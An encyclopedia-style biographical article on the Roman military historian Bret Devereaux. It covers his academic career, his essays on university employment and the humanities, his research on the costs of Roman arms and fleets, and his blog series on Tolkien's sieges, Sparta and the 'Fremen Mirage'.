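# Bret Devereaux: Roman military historian and author of the blog A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry

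## Training, teaching posts and the start of the blog

Bret C. Devereaux is an American historian of the ancient world who studies how the Roman economy and the Roman army shaped each other. He teaches at North Carolina State University (NC State) in Raleigh and has written a weekly history blog, A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry (ACOUP), since 2019. *About the Pedant*, the blog's biographical page, describes his interest in how wars and economic shifts affected ordinary households, and how those households determined what their states could do in war. He works on textile production, the economics of small farms and the burden of military service. He is also a lifelong fan of fantasy and science fiction.

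People outside Devereaux's field read him partly because his most popular writing connects military history with stories such as *The Lord of the Rings* and *Dune*. In *Bret Devereaux, 2018, engages with history through a new book*, an alumni profile by the UNC History Department, he attributed his following to writing about whatever film, series or news event people are already discussing, and to having professional training that, he said, most people who make history content online lack.

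### Education and the dissertation

Devereaux earned a BA in history at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, in 2007, an MA in classical civilizations at Florida State University in 2011, and a PhD in history at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) in 2018. Richard Talbert, a historian of Rome and of ancient geography, supervised his dissertation, "The Material and Social Costs of Roman Warfare", which covers the third and second centuries BCE.

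Devereaux wrote his dissertation on the goods Rome's wars consumed and the social strain they caused. Historians had traditionally explained Roman success by the number of men Rome could put into the field. In *When in Rome*, a profile for UNC's research office, Devereaux told Schmidt (2022) that this left him wondering what it took to feed, pay, supply and equip all those men. He was already working on the question two years before he finished the dissertation. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2016 conference paper called "Costs Beyond Manpower", on equipment in Rome's wars with Macedon. The dissertation is the basis of a book for Oxford University Press.

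Historians call the period he chose the Middle Republic. It covers roughly the third and second centuries BCE, when Rome, still a republic under two elected consuls, went from controlling Italy to dominating the Mediterranean. Rome's chief rivals were Carthage, in what is now Tunisia, and the kingdoms ruled by Alexander the Great's successors. By 133 BCE Rome held territory in Sicily, Spain, North Africa, Macedonia and Anatolia. In the introduction to a post on Roman breastplates, Devereaux (2026) wrote that he is most interested in a shorter span, from about 264 BCE, when the first war with Carthage began, to about 146 BCE, when Rome destroyed the city.

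Rome fought these wars with both its own citizens and the *socii* (Latin for "allies"), Italian communities that owed Rome soldiers under treaty, in many cases because Rome had beaten them first. The socii ran their own affairs at home. When Rome called for troops, they sent contingents and paid them, so the Roman treasury did not cover a good part of the cost of a Roman army. Any estimate of what Roman warfare cost therefore has to include what the socii spent.

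### Teaching posts

Devereaux began as a teacher of mythology and has since covered a good deal more than Rome.

| Years | Post | Main courses |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | Teaching assistant, then adjunct instructor, Florida State | Classical and ancient mythology |
| 2012–2018 | Teaching assistant and graduate instructor, UNC | History of Rome, History of Greece, Global History of Warfare |
| 2018–2020 | Visiting lecturer, UNC | Global History of Warfare, Early Modern Europe, ancient history survey |
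| 2020–2021 | Teaching assistant professor, NC State | Ancient Mediterranean World |
| 2021–2022 | Visiting lecturer, UNC | Global History of Warfare, History of Rome |
| From 2023 | Teaching assistant professor, NC State | Ancient Mediterranean World, US Naval History, US Military History |

His CV runs only to autumn 2024, but he still appears to hold the same post. His biographical page gives the same title, and on his blog Devereaux (2026) mentioned classes that went ahead despite the February snow, preparations for a new semester in August and the approaching end of that semester in November.

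None of these jobs carried tenure, a permanent appointment that a university can end only with difficulty. Devereaux (2023) explains how American academics get it in a *Collections* post on academic ranks. A department runs a national or international search, which usually takes six to eight months, and hires an assistant professor "on the tenure track". After five or six years, a committee of colleagues, with outside reviewers, examines that person's work. At a large university the committee looks mainly at research. Those who pass become associate professors with tenure, and those who fail leave.

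A non-tenure-track post does not lead to that review. Its holder works on a renewable or fixed contract, generally teaches more courses for less money, and has little or no say in running the department. Adjuncts have the worst terms, since universities pay them by the course, like outside contractors. Devereaux put the average at about $3,556 a course. At that rate, someone who taught two courses each semester would earn $14,224 a year without benefits. A tenure-track colleague in the humanities with the same teaching load might earn perhaps $60,000 to $75,000 with benefits, though that salary also pays for research and committee work.

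Job titles are a poor guide to the terms of these posts. North Carolina State University's *Open Rank Lecturer or Teaching Assistant Professor*, an advertisement from the history department, treats Devereaux's present title as non-tenure-track. In 2023 he described himself as non-tenure-track and wished he were not. But he pointed out that a "teaching assistant professor" may be a permanent member of a department, someone on a five-year term without renewal, or someone who is there for one semester. He also wrote that he had been adjunct faculty at three big state universities, though his CV uses the word "adjunct" only for Florida State.

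### His case about universities

Devereaux has argued in several places that American universities, and the politicians who fund them, have let other aims displace teaching and scholarship. He first made the argument about money, in "The Corner That State Universities Have Backed Themselves Into", which appeared in The Atlantic in August 2020 as campuses were deciding whether to reopen during the pandemic. ArtsJournal's *State Universities Backed Themselves, With Legislative Help, Into Some Terrible Corners* (2020) reproduced the passage that explains the title. In it, Devereaux argues that applicants cannot judge a professor's expertise, so a university competing for them has trouble advertising its teaching. It promises a pleasant student life instead, advertising climbing walls, gyms and dining halls, and then needs its students on campus.

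Going fully online would have meant waiving on-campus fees. According to the UNC History Department's *Bret Devereaux (PhD ’18) Writes Essay Featured in The Atlantic* (2020), Devereaux called it "the right, moral choice" but one that the system could never make, and he wanted universities to "abandon the business model of education". His account of the incentives is persuasive and does not assume that administrators were foolish, but it cannot settle whether closing was right. That depends on how one weighs infections against what students lose by learning online.

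His 2023 post applied similar reasoning to university teachers. Citing figures from the American Association of University Professors, he showed that tenured and tenure-track professors fell from 53 percent of appointments in 1985 to 33 percent in recent years, while adjuncts rose from 33 percent to 48 percent. Full-time teachers off the tenure track make up most of the rest. Devereaux argued that universities still need the teachers but now hire them on worse terms, which frees money for their leaders' own projects. He rejected the explanation that some people give, "elite overproduction", meaning that graduate schools turn out more PhDs than anyone needs.

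The figures support him on the terms of the jobs, but they do not rule out overproduction, because they show shares of jobs and not the number of people who want them. The two explanations also fit together fairly well. A university can offer $3,556 a course only if qualified people will accept it, and Devereaux himself wrote that a shrinking academic job market creates a supply of adjuncts trying to stay in the profession.

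Devereaux, who hoped for a tenured post himself, accused tenured professors of running a caste system through the committees that fill tenure-track jobs. He argued that some new PhDs get a permanent post almost at once, while others who are equally able miss the first round, take temporary teaching jobs, and find that this experience counts against them. As evidence he used an American Historical Association chart of 2021 hires by years since the PhD, which he read as showing that experience hurts applicants. Experience may hurt them, but the chart would lean towards recent graduates to some extent even if it didn't, because some candidates leave the profession after a year or two and committees may have passed over others for reasons the chart doesn't record. Comparing applicants with similar publications would be a better test. Devereaux offered his own case as one such comparison, writing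 that by the end of 2022 he had met the tenure standard at institutions that had declined to hire him in 2020.

Students repeatedly asked Devereaux when he would teach a course on Greek or Roman warfare, his speciality. He answered "never", because getting a new course into the catalogue took longer than any of his appointments lasted.

Devereaux wanted departments to hire from among experienced adjuncts and teaching-track staff, and to make teaching-track posts eligible for tenure, with more weight on teaching and less on research. He thought tenured professors should, by default, back non-tenure-track staff and graduate students who press for better conditions. He asked state legislatures to make funding conditional on replacing adjunct posts with tenure-line ones. In January 2024 he wrote about the treatment of temporary staff in "How to Treat Your Visiting Professors", published in the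 profession's newspaper, The Chronicle of Higher Education.

Devereaux's most debated essay, *Colleges Should Be More Than Just Vocational Schools* (New York Times, 2023), was about what universities teach. It opens with Marymount University in Virginia, whose trustees had voted unanimously to eliminate majors including mathematics, art, English, history and philosophy. Devereaux placed the vote in a longer run of closures, including 651 foreign-language programmes between 2013 and 2016, a figure that History News Network reprinted. In the central passage, which the historian John Fea reproduced in *A college without the liberal arts is a vocational school* (2023), Devereaux blamed both American parties. Republican governors such as Scott Walker in Wisconsin and Ron DeSantis in Florida made the headlines, but he called the cutting of education budgets "a bipartisan disease". He also answered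 the objection that students have simply stopped choosing these subjects, writing that their choices follow from decades of public talk, especially since the 2008 recession, that steers them away from the humanities.

This last step is the weakest in the essay. Politicians' scorn for the humanities is easy to document, but it is harder to show that the scorn changed what students chose to study. A recession would also send them towards nursing and computer science by making them worry about jobs. Marymount's list raises a further difficulty. In *The Return of Bad Arguments for the Humanities*, a writer at the consultancy Higher Education Strategy Associates complained that people use "liberal arts" and "humanities" as synonyms. Mathematics is a liberal art but not one of the humanities, so contempt for the humanities does not explain why a university would drop it.

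The most constructive reply came from a writer in the Columbus Free Press, who accused Devereaux of setting up a false opposition and of mourning a past that never existed. The writer argued that humanities professors should work their subjects into the rest of the curriculum. The writer's undergraduate friends in engineering miss reading and would eagerly take courses on the history, philosophy and literature of technology, but they will not change their majors. A reader commenting under Fea's post similarly proposed merging departments and offering a course that combines history, philosophy and English for students whose main interest is vocational, with a liberal arts minor for those who want more. Proposals like these might well reach more students than a defence of the history major does. But the courses would still need historians and philosophers to teach them, and a university that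 has closed its humanities departments will have fewer of them, so much of Devereaux's complaint about funding still holds.

### The start of the blog

Devereaux started ACOUP in 2019, during his first spell as a visiting lecturer at UNC and about a year after his doctorate. He comes closest to saying why in the alumni profile, where he explained how his subjects change with the times. He said that a few years earlier the subject had been *Game of Thrones*, and he had asked himself how he could use it "to get people thinking about the premodern world". The series ended in the spring of 2019, so the remark fits the blog's first year, but it explains his choice of topic better than his decision to start the blog.

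He teaches in much the same way. Schmidt watched him open a lecture on Rome with the scene in *Gladiator* in which a hand brushes the top of a wheat field. Devereaux stopped the film to point out that the crop is modern dwarf wheat, and that Roman wheat would have come up to the man's head. He told Schmidt that few of his students will need to know about the Romans for their work, but that a history class is a good place to learn how people argue for ideas.

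By the time of the alumni profile, he was saying that historians could no longer treat public outreach as optional. He said they have to go where the public is and write differently there, because a conference paper posted online tends not to engage readers. Money does not seem to have been his original motive, since his CV records payments from readers, through subscriptions on Patreon, only from 2020. In 2023 he wrote that the universities that employed him gave him no support for research or writing, so his readers were paying for his scholarship as well as the blog.

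## His research: why Rome won its wars

The usual explanation of Rome's success is that it had more soldiers than its enemies and could replace the ones it lost. Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BCE who knew Rome at first hand, reports that in 225 BCE the Romans and their allies in Italy had more than 700,000 men who could serve as infantry and 70,000 who could serve as cavalry. Seven years later the Carthaginian general Hannibal crossed the Alps with about 26,000 men. He beat Roman armies at the Trebia, Lake Trasimene and Cannae. Rome lost at least 15,000 men in each battle, but it raised new armies until it won the war.

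The historian Michael J. Taylor defended a modern version of this view in *Soldiers & Silver* (2020), which compares the armies and revenues of Rome, Carthage and three Hellenistic kingdoms founded by Alexander's successors. Rome had the smallest revenues of the five and the largest armies. Taylor concluded that states that conscripted heavily and taxed lightly did better than those that concentrated on collecting money.

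Manpower explains Rome's victory over Hannibal better than its victories in the Greek east. Devereaux puts Rome's peak strength against Carthage at about 185,000 men and writes that Rome beat Alexander's heirs with less than a third of that, or roughly 60,000. The two largest of their kingdoms could each raise about 80,000. A large reserve lets a state take risks, but men Rome never called up can't explain how its legions performed in battle.

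### Wealth as well as men

Devereaux argues that Rome won its wars because it put more into each soldier. He told Schmidt that Roman soldiers were "unusually well-equipped", not cheap and expendable. He thinks this was probably because they bought their own equipment until the first century BCE, and a man is likely to value his own life more than a king would.

This fits Taylor's finding that Rome was poor. A mail shirt that a farmer buys for himself never passes through the treasury, so it does not show up as state revenue, and neither does what the socii spent on their contingents. Rome could therefore have an expensive army on a small budget, as long as the alliance held. The UNC History Department similarly summarises the dissertation as showing that Rome had a wider range of resources to put into its wars and into maintaining its alliances in Italy.

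Devereaux also credits Rome with a mild advantage in supply. In a 2024 comparison of Roman and Hellenistic armies, he wrote that Rome could keep armies in the field all year, operate further from its bases and coordinate supplies between distant theatres. Ordinary Roman commanders did this routinely, whereas elsewhere it took an exceptional leader.

The argument about self-equipment also depends on how wealth was distributed among Italians. Poor farmers valued their lives as much as rich ones did but could not afford good armour, so the argument works only if Rome and its allies had a great many households that could.

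### Working out the iron

Devereaux set out to measure the difference in his 801-page dissertation, *The Material and Social Costs of Roman Warfare* (2018). He estimated the quantity of metal rather than adding up prices, because few prices survive for iron or for a smith's work, and those that do usually come from the wrong century.

Mail is armour made of interlinked metal rings, and its iron corrodes. Devereaux told Schmidt that archaeologists often find a fist-sized lump of hollow rust tubes, which formed around rings that have since disappeared. Rust takes up more room than the iron it came from, so measuring the lump directly would overestimate the metal. A materials engineer helped him reconstruct the original rings in software. He can then estimate the iron in a whole shirt, make similar estimates for items such as spearheads, and compare the results with the equipment of Carthaginians,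 Gauls, Iberians and Macedonians.

Suppose a ring has rusted into a tube 2 mm across, with a hollow 1 mm wide. Its cross-section contains π/4 × (2² − 1²), or about 2.36 square millimetres, of rust. Goethite, a common form of rust, fills about 2.9 times the volume of the iron it came from. Dividing by 2.9 gives 0.8 square millimetres of iron, which is a wire 1 mm thick. But if the rust is magnetite, another iron oxide, the factor is about 2.1, and the same tube implies 40 percent more iron. Mistaking one for the other affects the estimate for every ring in the shirt. The error matters less when Devereaux compares two armies, so long as he treats both sides' finds the same way and they have corroded the same way.

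Weight also leaves out labour, which made up much of the cost of mail. *A Comprehensive Study of Mail Armour* (Taylor 2023) describes how smiths probably made it. They drew or hammered iron into wire, coiled the wire round a rod and cut it into rings, then flattened, pierced and riveted the ends of each ring. In the usual European pattern, every ring passed through four others. A kilogram of mail therefore took far more work to make than a kilogram of plain sheet metal, and comparing armies by weight of iron alone probably understates what their mail was worth.

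Historians do not know what the ordinary soldier's bronze armour looked like. According to Polybius, men worth more than 10,000 drachmas wore mail, and the rest of the heavy infantry wore a bronze plate "a span" (about 23 cm) square. Modern artists usually draw this plate hung on leather straps. Devereaux argued in 2026 that Polybius probably mentioned only the main piece of a seven-part harness: front and back plates, two shoulder plates, two side plates and a wide belt. Sixty-seven of the later Italian breastplates survive from the fifth and fourth centuries BCE. The archaeologist Michael Burns found that the other pieces accompany every breastplate whose origin is secure.

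The estimated amount of bronze in a common soldier's armour changes nearly fivefold depending on how one sentence in Polybius is read. A single plate 23 cm square and 1 mm thick contains just under half a kilogram of bronze. On the dimensions Devereaux gives, the front plate, back plate and belt of the full harness come to about 2.2 kg at the same thickness, not counting the shoulder and side plates. Devereaux does not claim to have settled which reading is right, and says that only new finds could.

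### When Rome adopted mail

The Celts invented mail, and the earliest surviving pieces date from about 300 to 250 BCE, so some of Rome's enemies had it first. Rome's advantage, if it had one, lay in how many of its men wore mail and how early. Devereaux examined this question in a peer-reviewed article in the journal Chiron, *The Adoption and Impact of Roman Mail Armor* (2022).

Mail can help explain only the victories Rome won after adopting it. Martijn Wijnhoven, whose *European Mail Armour* is the standard catalogue of finds, dates Roman adoption to the early second century BCE. That is too late for the war with Hannibal, which ended in 201, but early enough for most of the wars with Macedon and the Seleucids. Taylor prefers an earlier date because of an S-shaped fastener from Baecula, a battlefield in Spain where Romans and Carthaginians fought in 208. In his review of *European Mail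 Armour* (2022), Devereaux also cites Baecula, and additional rings from Roman camps near Numantia, as early evidence that Wijnhoven missed. He adds that Wijnhoven shows little interest in what mail cost or how well it worked in battle, the questions Devereaux cares about most.

The fastener is good evidence that somebody at Baecula wore mail, but it doesn't show how common mail was, and there is little other evidence. Of the 94 finds Wijnhoven dated, only 12 percent, or about eleven, come from the three centuries before the first century CE. Devereaux attributes part of the gap to a change in burial customs. Wherever Rome took control in Italy, aristocrats stopped burying their dead with weapons and armour, so much of the evidence for the Roman army's equipment disappeared as the army grew.

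That also makes the comparison with Rome's enemies uneven. The evidence for the Romans is mainly Polybius' account of what each property class had to wear. Mail from outside Roman territory comes mostly from graves, which show what particular people owned and how their families chose to bury them. Roman soldiers may have had less equipment than the rules required, and graves are little help in working out what the ordinary man in a Gallic army wore.

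Polybius does not say how many soldiers belonged to the class that wore mail, and the total cost depends heavily on that share. A legion of the size he describes had about 3,000 heavy infantry. At 10 kg a shirt, it carried 6 tonnes of mail if one man in five wore it and 15 tonnes if half did. Polybius was also describing the army of 216 BCE but writing in the 140s, by which time mail had spread. Devereaux thinks the rule about who wore which armor may be right for 216, and that mail had entirely replaced the bronze plate by the start of the first century BCE.

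Better equipment may also have been partly a result of Rome's manpower. *Panoply and Identity during the Roman Republic* (2020), which traces how Romans gave up Greek-style equipment for Celtic swords, shields, helmets and mail, suggests that one cause may have been recruitment beyond the narrow class that had fought as Greek-style heavy infantry. Devereaux also agrees with Jeremy Armstrong and Nicholas Harrison that the bronze harness, whose sheet-bronze armour smiths could produce in quantity, helped warfare in Italy to expand in the fourth century. If so, manpower and equipment grew together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed to Rome's success.

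### The cost of fleets

Devereaux's other journal article, "Strategy and Cost" (Historia, 2020), reappraises Carthage's naval strategy in the First Punic War (264–241 BCE), which Rome and Carthage fought over Sicily. He had already worked on the subject in a 2016 conference paper, *Reassessing Polybius on Naval Power in the First Punic War*. That paper started from the distinction Polybius makes in Greek between building new ships and refitting old ones, which translators often blur.

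When Devereaux examined the two navies separately, he found that they built ships in very different patterns. Rome built in five or six short bursts between 261 and 243 BC. Carthage built intensively only once, in 256, and otherwise mostly repaired the ships it had, including captured Roman ones. The naval historian Michael Pitassi had argued that Rome built at a fairly steady rate, relying on earlier scholars who cut Polybius' figures for the largest fleets because they seemed implausible. Devereaux replied that other powers had also replaced whole fleets quickly, as the Ottomans did after their defeat at Lepanto in 1571.

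Cost explains the pattern. A fleet of galleys was nearly as expensive to maintain as to build, so Carthage, whose ships tended to survive, had little money left for new ones. Rome kept losing its ships and so did not have to pay for their upkeep. In the most extreme case, included on Devereaux's handout for the talk, a storm off Sicily in 255 left Rome with 80 of its 364 ships. Rome then built 220 new ones in three months, which Polybius himself found hard to believe. Because either side could recover so quickly, a victory at sea usually brought only a brief advantage. The battle of 241 ended the war because Carthage was exhausted and had an army trapped in Sicily that needed supplies.

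This is a persuasive account of why Carthage did not outbuild Rome, but it does not rule out the manpower explanation, because saving on upkeep only helps a state that can find new crews. Polybius says that a Roman warship in this war had 300 rowers. If the 284 ships lost in the storm carried close to that many each, Rome had to replace tens of thousands of men as well as the ships.

The argument also relies on Polybius' choice of words, and some historians trust him less. Christa Steinby thinks scholars have relied on him too heavily, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of her study, and that he is the source of the mistaken idea that Romans were landsmen who went to sea only when they had to. Rome had officials in charge of building and maintaining a fleet as early as 311 BCE. Polybius could be wrong about Roman inexperience and still use shipbuilding terms carefully, but Steinby's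 criticism is a reason to be cautious about his figures.

### How Carthage raised its armies

In April and May 2026, Devereaux published a five-part series on ACOUP about Carthage's land forces. He called Carthage the second greatest military power of the ancient Mediterranean, and blamed its reputation as a nation of peaceful merchants on stereotypes about easterners. He showed the scale of Carthage's war effort by adding up the armies that Polybius and the Roman historian Livy report for 215 BCE, the year after Cannae.

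| Theatre | Approximate strength |
|---|---|
| Hannibal's army in Italy | 50,000 |
| Hanno's army in southern Italy | 18,200 |
| Three armies in Spain | 60,000 |
| Expedition to Sardinia | 13,500 |
| Troops transferred to Africa | 20,000 |
| Total | 162,000 |

These are paper strengths, and Devereaux filled some gaps by estimating attrition. The total leaves out the fleet and any Carthaginian citizens under arms at home. Even so, Rome's peak was only about a seventh higher. At the height of the war, Rome's advantage lay more in the men it could still call up than in its numbers in the field.

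Carthage reached this total in a very different way. As Devereaux explains in the third part, the core consisted of conscripts from subject communities in North Africa, and the state itself seems to have paid and equipped these men. In Numidia, west of Carthage, and in Iberia, long-serving generals raised men through kinship and patronage, as local strongmen did. Mercenaries and allies made up the rest. Devereaux argues that some peoples who had supplied mercenaries became vassals and allies of Carthage as it gained more direct power in Spain, Gaul and Italy during the third century.

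Few citizens served overseas, and Polybius thought that they had largely given up soldiering. Greek and Roman writers rarely covered North Africa, but citizen troops appear in nearly every war they describe there. Devereaux therefore hypothesizes that citizens kept fighting in North Africa.

The series supports his emphasis on alliances. Most of Hanno's 17,000 infantry were Roman allies (socii) who had changed sides, so about a tenth of Carthage's soldiers in 215 came from Rome's own alliance system. Each ally that defected took men and equipment from Rome and gave them to Hannibal, and Rome survived because enough of the others stayed loyal.

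The comparison with Carthage gives less support to the claim that better equipment helped Rome win. Devereaux calls the evidence for Carthaginian arms "infuriatingly limited". It consists largely of a few engraved seals, some monuments that may reflect Carthaginian styles, and brief descriptions by Greek and Roman writers. He thinks Carthaginian heavy infantry had helmets, body armour, large shields and spears, and may have looked quite Roman by the end of the war with Hannibal. If so, Rome probably had only a small advantage in equipment over the one enemy that came close to beating it, and superior equipment would explain more about its victories over other peoples.

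### The book

In *Fireside Friday, October 28, 2022 (The Book Project)*, Devereaux told readers that he would stop blogging for November to work on the book based on his dissertation. By August 2023, six chapters were in review at Oxford University Press under the title *Why the Romans Always Won*. The Partial Historians' *Special Episode*, a podcast interview from February 2024, still used this title and described the book as under contract. Devereaux's CV of autumn 2024 lists it as *Of Arms and Men: Why Rome Always Won*.

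The UNC History Department expected the book to be published in 2025, but it appears to be still pending, with no announced date. In April 2026, a reader commenting on ACOUP still called it a "book project".

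## The blog: what he argues about war in fiction and in history

Devereaux's most popular series by page views is "The Siege of Gondor", six posts that began to appear in May 2019. It examines the attack on the city of Minas Tirith in Peter Jackson's film *The Return of the King* and in the J.R.R. Tolkien novel on which it is based.

In most of his series on fiction, Devereaux picks a film, novel or game that readers already know, asks whether its armies could march, eat and fight as they do in the story, and uses the answer to explain how real armies did these things. He uses bad examples as well as good ones. In *The Siege of Eregion, Part I*, Devereaux (2025) called a long siege in Amazon's *The Rings of Power* "a mess" and drew his lessons from its mistakes.

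### The Siege of Gondor

In *The Siege of Gondor, Part I*, Devereaux (2019) asks whether the attackers start with a sensible aim. Sauron, the ruler of Mordor, wants to destroy the kingdom of Gondor by taking its capital, Minas Tirith. Devereaux thinks this could have worked, because a pre-modern state kept most of its officials in one place, and whoever held a fortified city could control the farmland around it. He adds that most ancient and medieval campaigns aimed at a siege, and that armies usually met in the open because one was trying to stop the other from reaching a city.

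He then checks the march. Interviews about the film suggest that Jackson's team assumed about 200,000 orcs. They leave the fortress of Minas Morgul five abreast on a single road, forming 40,000 rows. At four feet a row, the column is 30 miles long. Infantry covers about 10 miles a day on decent roads, so the last orcs would set out about three days after the first. A real commander would send such an army by several routes, as Napoleon did in 1805, but the forest between Mordor and Gondor has too few roads.

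Food is less of a problem. Minas Tirith is about 60 miles away, and a soldier can carry roughly ten days' food, enough for about 120 miles. That covers the march there and back but leaves nothing for the fighting, so the army also needs wagons. The army can't keep adding wagons for a long siege, because the drivers and draught animals eat part of the load every day.

Tolkien's version is easier to believe. His army is perhaps half the size and comes by two routes. A column of 50,000, marching as in the film, would be under eight miles long. Devereaux estimates that 60,000 orcs with food for 20 days would need 2,000 wagons, which he considers a large but possible number. If each wagon and its team took up 40 feet, though, they would stretch for 15 miles in single file, which would bring back some of the original difficulty. Devereaux also suggests, more convincingly, that the army travelled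 light and expected supplies by water, which was about twenty times more efficient than land transport. Tolkien mentions barges, but the supply plan is Devereaux's guess.

Sauron's commander, an immortal wraith called the Witch King, assaults the city almost at once, and Devereaux thinks he is right to, because the army will run out of food and help for Gondor is on its way. Devereaux compares the plan to Caesar's and Alexander's risky advances beyond their supplies, and warns that Mark Antony lost an army and a fleet that way. He discussed the siege on a podcast in 2021, in an episode whose title calls the Witch King "a Bad Man, a Good General". In *The Siege of Eregion, Part V*, Devereaux (2025) still held the Witch King up as a model, because he had reserves left when enemy cavalry appeared behind him.

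This praise fits the novel's Witch King better than the film's. Jackson's army has apparently posted no scouts or rearguard when the horsemen of Rohan arrive to relieve the city. Devereaux (2019) points out in *The Siege of Gondor, Part IV* that orcs in the novel have blocked the road with ditches, and that the riders get past only because a local guide leads them through the forest.

The defenders also do better in the book. Devereaux (2019), in *The Siege of Gondor, Part II*, explains their plan as defence in depth, in which they give up ground slowly so that the attacker loses men, time and order at each line. Faramir, the son of Gondor's ruler, Denethor, takes reinforcements to the ruined city of Osgiliath while Gondor still holds it, then retreats in stages, and Denethor has cavalry ready to cover the last stretch. In the film, Denethor instead sends Faramir on a cavalry charge against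 orcs in Osgiliath. A charge works mainly by frightening infantry into running, and infantry behind stone walls have little reason to run. These orcs also have a river at their backs.

Devereaux also objected that Osgiliath was 30 miles away, too far for a charge. A commenter calculated from the novel that it was a little over 12. Others corrected his statement that Gondor's warning beacons did not run towards Rohan, since Tolkien describes a line of them as far as its border. Devereaux (2019), in *The Siege of Gondor, Part III*, also overestimates the weight of the iron on the front of a siege tower, putting it at about 27 tonnes when a plate 60 feet by 20 and an inch thick would weigh about 22. None of these mistakes overturns a main conclusion, because the tower is still far too heavy for its wheels and the charge would still be senseless at 12 miles.

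Devereaux admires Tolkien most for his treatment of morale. Mordor's catapults throw the heads of dead soldiers into Minas Tirith, and by the time the gate breaks, few defenders are willing to stand. Devereaux connects this with Tolkien's service at the Somme in 1916, and notes that far more real cities fell through surrender or betrayal than by assault.

His later series on Helm's Deep, an earlier battle in the same story, is about the wizard Saruman's failed attack on a fortress in Rohan with what looks like a professional force. Devereaux (2020), in *The Battle of Helm’s Deep, Part V*, argues that Saruman had not done the organising and training that complicated operations need. Devereaux considers Mordor's army better prepared, but his evidence is mixed and supports the contrast better for the two commanders' planning than for their troops. He thinks the neat ranks of Mordor's army come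 from Jackson's borrowing of Nazi propaganda imagery. He also suspects that its orcs were poorly trained, because their general has to order the pikes to the front, which well-drilled infantry would do by habit.

### Sparta

"This. Isn't. Sparta.", a seven-part series from August and September 2019, is about the historical Sparta and its modern admirers. Devereaux (2019) wrote *This. Isn't. Sparta. Part I* in response to two New Republic articles about the value of Sparta, one of which he thought deeply mistaken. He wanted to dispel the image, familiar from the film *300*, of Sparta as a society of equals who were the best soldiers in Greece.

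Devereaux first argues that describing only Sparta's male citizens leaves out nearly everyone who lived there. The full citizens, the spartiates, depended on the labour of helots, an enslaved population. In *This. Isn’t. Sparta, Part V*, Devereaux (2019) estimated that helots, other underclasses and women made up about 90 percent of Sparta. In *This. Isn’t. Sparta. Retrospective*, Devereaux (2022) put the helots alone at 65 to 85 percent of the population in the fifth century BCE, compared with about 18 percent enslaved in Roman Italy in 225 BCE and 32 percent in the American South in 1860.

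Devereaux rejects some scholars' description of helots as serfs because Greek writers had terms for tenants and debt-bondsmen but did not use them for helots, and because medieval serfs had legal protection against violence that helots lacked.

The second argument is that this oppression did not make Sparta militarily dominant. In *This. Isn't. Sparta. Part VII*, Devereaux (2019) grants that Spartans were better than other Greeks at some kinds of fighting, but finds their record in battle average. He also insists on judging an army by whether it achieves its state's aims.

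Critics said Devereaux was decades behind the scholarship on Sparta. Paul Cartledge, whose work shaped the field from the 1970s, saw Sparta as an abnormal state organised for war against its own helots. Since about 2000, Stephen Hodkinson and others have argued that ancient writers exaggerated Sparta's oddity and that its citizens lived much as other Greeks did. Devereaux replied that specialists still dispute the point. The historian M.H. Hansen published a rebuttal of Hodkinson in 2009, and Cartledge still found Hansen more convincing in 2018. Devereaux also pointed to places where he had followed Hodkinson, including Hodkinson's view that Sparta's army was fairly typical.

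His stronger reply is that the dispute mostly concerns the citizens. However ordinary their lives were, Sparta still had the helots. Richard Talbert, who later supervised Devereaux's dissertation, estimated that there were 200,000 of them, Hodkinson 162,000, and Thomas Figueira 75,000 to 118,000. Devereaux treats Figueira's figure as a minimum and uses a range of 100,000 to 200,000. If his 65 percent goes with 100,000 helots, there were about 54,000 other people, so even 75,000 helots would have been a majority, at 58 percent of the total. He claims only that such a majority was unique among whole states, which matters because some Caribbean sugar colonies had even larger enslaved majorities.

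The evidence on how Spartans treated children and helots is less secure. Part I had described the *agoge*, the harsh upbringing of citizen boys, and in *This. Isn't. Sparta. Part II*, Devereaux (2019) likened it to the training of child soldiers in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group. When critics doubted that any society could be so cruel, he answered that some are today. His answer shows that such cruelty is possible, but the ancient reports of it in Sparta could still be false. He concedes that Plutarch and Cicero wrote late and may describe a distorted version of the *agoge*. He relies more on Xenophon, a contemporary who admired Sparta but says nothing in defence of how it treated the helots.

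Devereaux made two corrections, acknowledging that he should have made clear that the *agoge* did not teach boys to fight and that the famous killing of weak infants probably never happened. He attributed the first mistake to his method. To persuade admirers of Sparta, he had accepted the ancient sources they trusted and worked out the consequences, instead of beginning with reasons to doubt Plutarch. This is a good way to argue with someone who would otherwise cite those sources in reply, but it can leave readers unsure which claims Devereaux himself believes.

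In July 2023 he condensed the case for Foreign Policy under the headline "Spartans Were Losers". MetaFilter's *Spartans Were Losers* quotes his verdict that Spartan society was "singularly unworthy of emulation or praise". The Federalist's *Is This Sparta* (2023) replied that he had ignored a well-earned reputation and that his term "proto-fascist" contradicted his argument, since fascist states are militaristic and he had described the Spartans as weaklings. The second objection does not follow, because a state can glorify war and be mediocre at it. The first has more force against the headline than against the series, because Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BCE after a 27-year war, and an average military record does not make the Spartans losers.

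In *Grokking þe History of Antiquity*, the economist Brad DeLong objected to Devereaux's treatment of *Gates of Fire*, Steven Pressfield's novel about the battle of Thermopylae. Devereaux had used Pressfield's name as a label for uncritical admiration of Sparta. According to DeLong, the novel shows equality only among the full citizens and makes very clear that they sat on top of a steep hierarchy. If DeLong is right, Devereaux chose his label badly, though his account of the historical Sparta does not depend on it.

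### The Fremen Mirage

In early 2020, Devereaux wrote a series against the idea, common among admirers of Sparta, that a hard life makes good soldiers. He named it after the Fremen, the desert people who overthrow an interstellar empire in Frank Herbert's *Dune*. In *The Fremen Mirage Part IIIa*, Devereaux (2020) defines the theory's main claims as follows: poverty and harsh country make people morally pure and good at fighting, wealth makes them corrupt and weak, and history therefore alternates between the two. To show that he had not invented the theory, Devereaux (2020) reprinted a popular meme from the novelist G. Michael Hopf in *The Fremen Mirage, Part IV*. The meme begins "Hard times create strong men."

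The theory implies that poorer, less settled peoples should usually beat richer ones. Devereaux started with prehistory, when farmers and the first states faced such peoples. Farming and states then spread over most of the world, which is hard to explain if luxury ruins armies. In the first part, which MetaFilter's *Hard times make strong cliches* (2020) quotes, he made clear that he thought it very unlikely that "knife-wielding warriors" could overrun an industrial civilisation.

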